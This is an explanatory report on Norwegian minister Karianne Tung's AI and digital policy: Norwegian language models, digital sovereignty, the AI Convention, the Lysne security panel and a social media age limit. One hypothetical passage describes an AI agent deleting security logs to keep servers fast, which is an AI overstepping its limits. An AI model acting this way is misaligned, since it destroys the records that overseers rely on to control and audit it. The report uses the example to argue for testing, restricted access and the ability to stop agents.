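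An agreement with the publishers also makes the models safer to use. NorwAI, a research centre at NTNU, released its own Norwegian models in May 2024. It later found that some of its training data contained more copyrighted material than it had hoped, according to its director, Gulla, in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*.

### What small models can do

NorwAI's users told it that the Norwegian models generally could not replace the large international ones. Gulla replied that replacing them had never been the intention. One advantage of the Norwegian models is that an organisation can run a small one on its own machines, so sensitive information stays in-house. It can also adapt the model to a field such as health or construction, where the terms and rules are specifically Norwegian. And because the National Library documents its training data, users can find out what a model was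 trained on.

Sigma2 goes further and says that a small model refined for a well-defined field can "most certainly" outperform a far larger one there. That is plausible for some tasks, but Sigma2 supplies the computing power for these models and offers no test results. Gulla's evidence is from April 2025, when experiments in the health sector had shown that international models did not understand the professional terminology well enough. Those models have improved greatly since, so each hospital or agency would have to test whether the advantage still holds. The largest foreign models are clearly ahead for general reasoning, programming, and long or complicated tasks.

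Small models also need people to run and maintain them. Several small companies and agencies asked NorwAI to host its models because they could not do so themselves, but the centre had neither the mandate nor the resources to do this permanently. It also had resources for only limited work on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend. KI-fabrikken can help adapt and test models, which Sigma2 sees as half the work. A public body without technical staff will still find it easier to buy a finished product from a large foreign supplier.

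### Which decisions were Tung's

Tung played a smaller part in this work than her presence at openings suggests. She announced the 80 per cent target herself, and KI Norge belongs to an agency under her ministry. But she did not have the authority to decide on the supercomputers, and the National Library answers to the culture minister. In her letter of May 2025, Tung wrote that the research minister had contributed to her answer on AI infrastructure, and that the defence and justice ministers had contributed on secure computing and cloud services.

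Each ministry was also responsible for AI in its own sector, as Riksrevisjonen's *Kunstig intelligens* explains, so mostly other people had to meet the target Tung had set. About seven in ten public bodies told Ramboll in 2026 that they found the political signals on AI clear and binding only to some extent or less.

### The argument over digital sovereignty

In the May 2025 letter, Tung agreed that Norway needed to strengthen its digital sovereignty. By March 2026 she was wary of the term. Six members of the Socialist Left Party had asked the Storting, in one of eight proposals, to make digital sovereignty an overriding goal. In her reply, attached to *Dokument 8:119 S (2025-2026)* (2026), she wrote that the term could be misleading because it might suggest that Norway should go it alone. She preferred "digital room for action" ("digitalt handlingsrom"), meaning the ability to act independently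 even while depending on others.

Olivia illustrates why Tung thought full national control was unrealistic. It is the Government's main asset for Norwegian AI, but it is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips, and both companies are American.

Tung wrote that 75 per cent of Norwegian public bodies used Microsoft as a supplier. The six members wanted a national plan for phasing out platforms such as Microsoft 365 in central government and critical services, starting in 2026, and pointed to Denmark as a model. Tung accepted that depending on a few companies was a vulnerability Norway had to take seriously, but she rejected a national exit plan. She thought each organisation should assess its own dependence and be ready to move its services if necessary. Digdir was leading a working group on how to make this easier, for instance by setting out principles for moving data between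 cloud services and estimating the cost of leaving one.

She also rejected a state-owned and state-run cloud service. The Government had chosen to let one or a few companies build and operate a closed national cloud, with requirements for national control. A state-run cloud was the most expensive option it had studied, and outside reviewers had advised against going ahead with one without further study. Tung conceded that the worsening security situation made it necessary to check whether the choice was still right, and the Government had decided on a short review before the project's next stage.

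*Meir av alt, raskare* (Åsnes, 2026), a July profile of Tung in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, reported that critics accused her of being a cheerleader in her dealings with American technology giants. The profile opens with Tung speaking at TEK Norge's first AI conference, in the basement of the former American embassy in Oslo.

Her reply to the Storting does not really fit that description. She praised American services as user-friendly and secure, but she also called the concentration of critical infrastructure in a few companies a weakness and wanted more European and open-source alternatives. In *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne* (2026), Henning Meese, the editor of the Norwegian Computerworld, even credited her with raising the problem of Norway's dependence on Big Tech.

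The better criticism is that she left so much to each organisation. A small municipality can assess its dependence on Microsoft, but it has little chance of negotiating better terms or building an alternative alone. The 80 per cent target probably also increased this dependence, since most public bodies use AI for drafts, summaries and chatbots, which are easiest to get from their existing large suppliers.

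### Verdicts on her tenure

The commentator Arild Haraldsen gave the harshest assessment. In *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte* (2026), he argued that the 80 per cent target measured activity rather than results and made AI a goal in itself. Digdir and DFØ had identified management, funding and cooperation between public bodies as the main obstacles to digitalisation, but in his view Tung had dealt with none of them. He also found her hesitant and unclear in her response to the large technology companies.

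But Haraldsen put part of the blame on the minister's job itself. He thinks digitalisation would benefit society most in health, where the digitalisation minister has almost no say. Regional health authorities run the hospitals under the health minister, and IT purchases must meet the strict privacy and security requirements of the law on patient records. Mistakes in health systems can also put patients at risk, while those in other public systems mostly cause administrative trouble.

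Meese was much kinder. He saw good arguments for calling Tung the most visible and the clearest of the ministers responsible for digitalisation over 30 years. He granted that visibility is not an achievement by itself and that what matters is getting things done. Still, he thought that important questions about technology only get a proper political debate if the public knows who the minister is and what she wants. The IT industry also praised her, and *Høye forventninger til arvtakeren* (Mehammer, 2026) quoted the verdict that she had been "a warrior". This praise deserves some caution, since the industry benefits commercially from a minister who wants every public body to use AI.

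Haraldsen and Meese agree that Tung was a clear voice in public debate, and differ mainly over how much that matters. Haraldsen has the better case on results. The use of AI grew quickly while Tung was minister, but it is hard to show what the public gained from it, and her target was never designed to measure that. His criticism of funding and cooperation across sectors is less fair, because she could not decide those alone. She had much more control over the wording of the target and the late opening of KI Norge.

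## AI risks, the Council of Europe convention and rules for platforms

Tung wanted far more people to use AI, but she also warned of its dangers, including at international summits in Paris in February 2025 and in Delhi a year later. She spoke mostly about disinformation, children's safety and democratic rights, and usually called for common international rules in response.

### From Paris to Delhi

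Karianne Tung attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the guests included US Vice President J. D. Vance, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025), she said Norway would use the opportunities of AI but had to ensure that AI development upheld "fundamental democratic values and basic rights". She promised to work for this in talks on international regulation. Her statement named no particular danger, but her programme included a visit to Google's AI hub about protecting children online and a workshop on AI and children's development.

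She was more specific in Delhi, where she warned that false or manipulated content can spread within minutes and cause real harm, according to NDTV's *AI A Knife, It Can Be Used To Butter Bread Or Kill*. The Tribune's *Happy that Norway, India share democratic approach to AI to benefit everyone* (2026) reported that she also told the news agency ANI that AI had to benefit every society and country.

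| Risk she named in Delhi | What she proposed |
|---|---|
| Disinformation on social media | Global regulation, because voluntary measures are not enough |
| Harm to children and young people online | Making their protection a top priority |
| AI systems that break international or humanitarian law | Shared global standards |
| People losing trust in AI, and so losing its benefits | Ethical AI under laws such as the AI Act |
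| Countries and people left behind | International agreements and digital inclusion |

These proposals are very general. "Global standards" could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a list of principles, and neither interview covered who would write them or what would happen to a country that ignored them. Tung did describe the AI Act as a robust framework that Norway was implementing, although the Government had not yet sent a bill to the Storting.

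### Is AI like a knife?

Tung told NDTV that AI is like a knife, which you can choose to use for buttering bread or for killing someone.

The comparison fits disinformation well, because one person can use a program to fake a video of a politician while another uses it for a school project. It fits less well where nobody intends harm, as in the equality ombud's example of a medical system that is less accurate for people with dark skin.

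A focus on responsible use is least suited to AI systems that act on their own. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its servers running fast, and the agent deletes the security logs because they take up space. Nobody at the company chose that, so telling staff to use the tool responsibly would not have helped much. The company would have done better to test the agent first, limit its access and make sure someone could stop it.

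The comparison with knives also makes Tung's own policy sound more limited than it is. Countries deal with knives mostly by punishing people who misuse them, whereas the AI Act puts many of its duties on the companies that make AI systems.

### A report on superintelligence

The Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, and NIM, Norway's national human rights institution, wrote a joint report on superintelligence, *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter*. It defines superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human capabilities and describes four possible versions of 2030, in which control lies with companies, states, global institutions, or "everyone (and no one)".

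The two bodies argue that human control over superintelligence matters because losing it could have severe consequences. They do not claim that superintelligence is certain to come, and they note that people disagree about how far humans could control it.

They also think it matters who controls superintelligent systems. States have a legal duty to uphold human rights and companies do not, so if companies ran these systems without public oversight, people's rights would in practice depend on contract terms. But a government with a superintelligence could become too powerful for anyone to hold in check.

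The Board and NIM reach a conclusion on international rules close to Tung's. They doubt that any country can regulate superintelligence alone and want shared rules and institutions. They also say that outsiders must be able to audit such systems and that power over them should be spread out. Tung's comparison of AI to a knife assumes that a person controls it, but the Board and NIM think that might stop being true.

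### The Lysne panel

After Tung left, the Government began preparing for more extreme risks. In October 2026 it was working on a new AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026).

On 13 November the ministry appointed an expert panel to assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The panel has eight members and must report by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). Olav Lysne, a professor at the university OsloMet and a researcher at the research centre SimulaMet, leads it. The scenarios range from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control (Jørgenrud, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, 2026).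 The Government will use the panel's advice in its new AI strategy and in a revision of the national security strategy.

In three and a half months, the panel can probably sort known risks by urgency, but it will hardly have time for its own research on such a wide range of threats. The short deadline makes sense mainly because the AI strategy is due in the first half of 2027.

The Lysne panel is temporary and deals only with security, so it is much less than the independent AI council the Conservatives had wanted. Still, its appointment suggests that the Government wanted more on security than the existing advisory bodies Tung had pointed to in 2024 could offer.

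### What the AI Convention requires

The AI Convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, partly met Tung's wish for global agreements before she went to Paris or Delhi. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. Norway is a full member and took part in the negotiations, whereas it had no vote on the EU's AI Act. Eleven non-member countries also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

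Norway signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The Council of Europe listed nine other signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU.

A country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its rules. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it can enter into force. It then does so on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the wait would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

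The Convention and the AI Act overlap, but they approach AI from different sides:

| | AI Act | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Common rules for AI in the single market | AI that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Who has the duties | Mostly those who develop or use AI systems | States, which can extend the rules to private companies |
| Information for people affected | Mainly for the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | For any system that could significantly affect human rights |
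| Complaints | To the supervisory authority | An effective way to complain to a competent authority |

Under the Convention, people must get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced. They should also be told when they are dealing with a machine.

### Is the AI law enough to ratify?

When Tung's ministry sent out the draft AI law in June 2025, it also asked for views on ratifying the Convention. It acknowledged that existing Norwegian law did not meet every obligation in all situations, but thought the new AI law would fill the gaps.

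Legal researchers from the University of Oslo disagreed. In their reply to the consultation, Arnesen, Baste, Esayas and colleagues (2025) argued that the AI Act mainly sets duties for developers and users and gives few rights to the people affected. They gave the example of AI in medical devices, which usually falls under Annex I, whereas the Act's rights to information and explanation cover Annex III. A patient might therefore never learn that AI had influenced their treatment, even though the Convention would require that they be told if the system could significantly affect their rights.

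For public services, the ministry relied partly on the general rules for how authorities handle cases, which it thought already implied much of what the Convention requires. The researchers accepted this reading as possible, but found the resulting rights unclear and unpredictable. They asked the ministry to review the laws for each sector and add rights where necessary.

The researchers have the stronger argument, because an implied right to information is of little use to patients who do not know they have a reason to ask.

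NIM supported both ratification and the AI law, and its *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) did not raise this problem. According to NIM, parts of the AI Act on policing may fall outside the EEA Agreement, but the Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights could still limit how the police use AI.

The ministry considered some of those limits already in place. Norwegian police have no legal authority to use live facial recognition in public places or to predict which individuals will commit crimes, so both are illegal without a new ban. The Oslo researchers largely agreed but thought writing the bans into law would make them clearer.

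They also thought Norway could go further than the AI Act in some areas. The Act is meant to create the same rules everywhere, but in their view it does not stop a country from restricting AI in a particular sector or giving people more rights. Jørgenrud asked Micaelsen about stricter Norwegian rules when the Lysne panel first met.

In September 2025 ratification was still a proposal. The ministry was counting on the delayed AI law to meet some of the Convention's obligations. By the ministry's account, Norway could not fully meet its obligations if it became bound by the Convention before that law was in place.

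### Meta and its users' posts

In June 2024 Tung challenged Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its plan to train AI on users' posts. Meta paused the plan in Europe that month at the request of the Irish data protection authority, but went ahead in 2025. The Irish authority leads supervision of Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, so Tung could put pressure on Meta but had no power to stop the plan.

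Norway ran into a similar problem when it tried to keep children off social media.

### An age limit of 15, or 16

In June 2025 the Government announced a law that would ban platforms from offering their services to children under 15. Tung worked on it with Lene Vågslid, the minister for children and families, and spoke mainly about age checks and the technology companies. She said that Norway wanted to find "joint solutions on age verification" with the EU (Norwegian Government, *Norway Moves Forward with Age Limit for Social Media*, 2025). The Government admitted that no fully effective method existed. Tung was still calling for a coordinated European approach in October (Brandstätter, *Social-media age verification needs Europe to work in step, Norway's Tung says*, 2025).

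The consultation drew more than 8,000 replies. Some respondents argued that children in the same school year should get access together, and on 24 April 2026 the Government moved the limit to 1 January of the year a child turns 16. The increase is smaller for children born later in the year. A child born on 1 January would get access on their sixteenth birthday, but one born on 31 December would get it the day after turning 15.

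The draft covers services where users create profiles, contact others and publish content without an editor. According to the Norwegian Government's *EEA-hearing*, the Government was considering exemptions for computer games, buying and selling, messaging, and closed groups for schools and leisure activities.

It was also considering whether to limit the law to "harmful" social media, meaning services whose design, features or content may harm children. Platforms would then have a reason to become safer, since doing so could let them keep their young users. But an authority would have to decide which services are harmful, and companies and parents might find its decisions hard to predict.

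### Who would have to obey the law?

Tung said in April 2026 that social media companies, not children, were responsible for keeping children off their platforms. In the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian Social Media age restrictions Law on Track to Be Introduced* (2026), she demanded that the companies introduce effective age verification and "comply with the law from day one".

Seven weeks later, Norway gave a different account of the law in reply to questions from the European Commission. It said the draft was intended to impose obligations only on users, not on companies. The draft also has no penalties for children or their parents. By this account, the law would at first not require companies to check anyone's age, and nobody would be penalised for ignoring the limit.

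The reason lies in EU law, which also applies in Norway through the EEA Agreement:

1. Under the e-Commerce Directive, online services generally follow the law of the country where the company is based. A platform based in Ireland does not normally have to follow separate Norwegian rules.
2. Norway can make exceptions for particular services, but not through a general law for all social media.
3. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to protect minors. The Commission accepts that countries can set a minimum age alongside it.
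4. The DSA did not yet apply in Norway in August 2026, almost four years after the EU adopted it.

Norway plans to set the age limit itself and use the DSA to make platforms enforce it. Once the DSA applies in Norway, companies could face fines of up to 6 per cent of their global annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Until then, the Government can only expect companies to cooperate.

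*Social media restrictions hard to impose* (NewsinEnglish.no, June 2026) reported that the Government had watered down the proposal because it feared that fines would break European trade rules. That is a fair description of the change from June 2025, when the Government spoke of prohibiting platforms from serving children. But the Government had little choice while the DSA was not in force in Norway. Tung can still be criticised for telling the public that companies "must" comply when the draft did not oblige them to.

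### Comments from Brussels

In comments sent on 7 August 2026, the European Commission called a minimum age a worthy objective, but warned that imposing duties on companies based elsewhere in the single market would breach the e-Commerce Directive (*Notification 2026/9007/NO*, 2026). Even after Norway adopts the DSA, the Norwegian law must not add its own duties for platforms.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2026), which checks that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow the EEA Agreement, thought the draft law might impose obligations on companies. It noted that the law "applies to social media services" aimed at Norway and that children "should not have access", which suggests that somebody must control access. It asked Norway to state clearly that companies based abroad have no obligations under the law. It was also concerned that the ministry could grant exemptions and define harmful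 services without clear conditions in the law.

### Checking a user's age

Datatilsynet wanted the law to specify how companies should check age, because it saw a privacy risk in letting them choose the method, according to MLex's *Norway social media age ban should specify age verification method, watchdog says* (2026). This is sensible advice, since a poor check could give platforms even more information about children. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position, because a Norwegian rule requiring a particular method would probably count as a duty on companies.

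A common European tool could solve much of this, so Tung's insistence on a European solution looks well founded. The Commission has designed one that lets people prove they are over a certain age without revealing their identity or exact age. It says the design is technically complete and ready for countries to use, either as a separate app or in the EU's digital identity wallet.

Age limits without proper checks do not work very well. Snapchat and TikTok already have age requirements, yet 47 per cent of Norwegian 11- and 12-year-olds use Snapchat and 33 per cent use TikTok. Life in Norway's *Norway Wants to Ban Social Media for Children Under 15* cites these figures from an August 2026 survey by Medietilsynet, the media authority. The share of 9- and 10-year-olds on at least one social media service fell from 67 per cent in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2026, before any new law. The Government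 credits measures such as screen-time guidelines and mobile-free schools with reducing children's use.

Medietilsynet supports a higher age limit but has warned against treating it as a solution on its own. It wants more attention to the features that make social media risky, and to children's rights to information and free expression. Features such as autoplay and recommendation algorithms would remain when teenagers got access.

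On 13 August 2026 the Government said that the replies from Brussels were positive and that it still aimed to send a bill to the Storting before the end of the year. Neither authority had objected to a national age limit as such, but both had attached conditions. Tung left office four weeks later, with no date set for the age limit to take effect.
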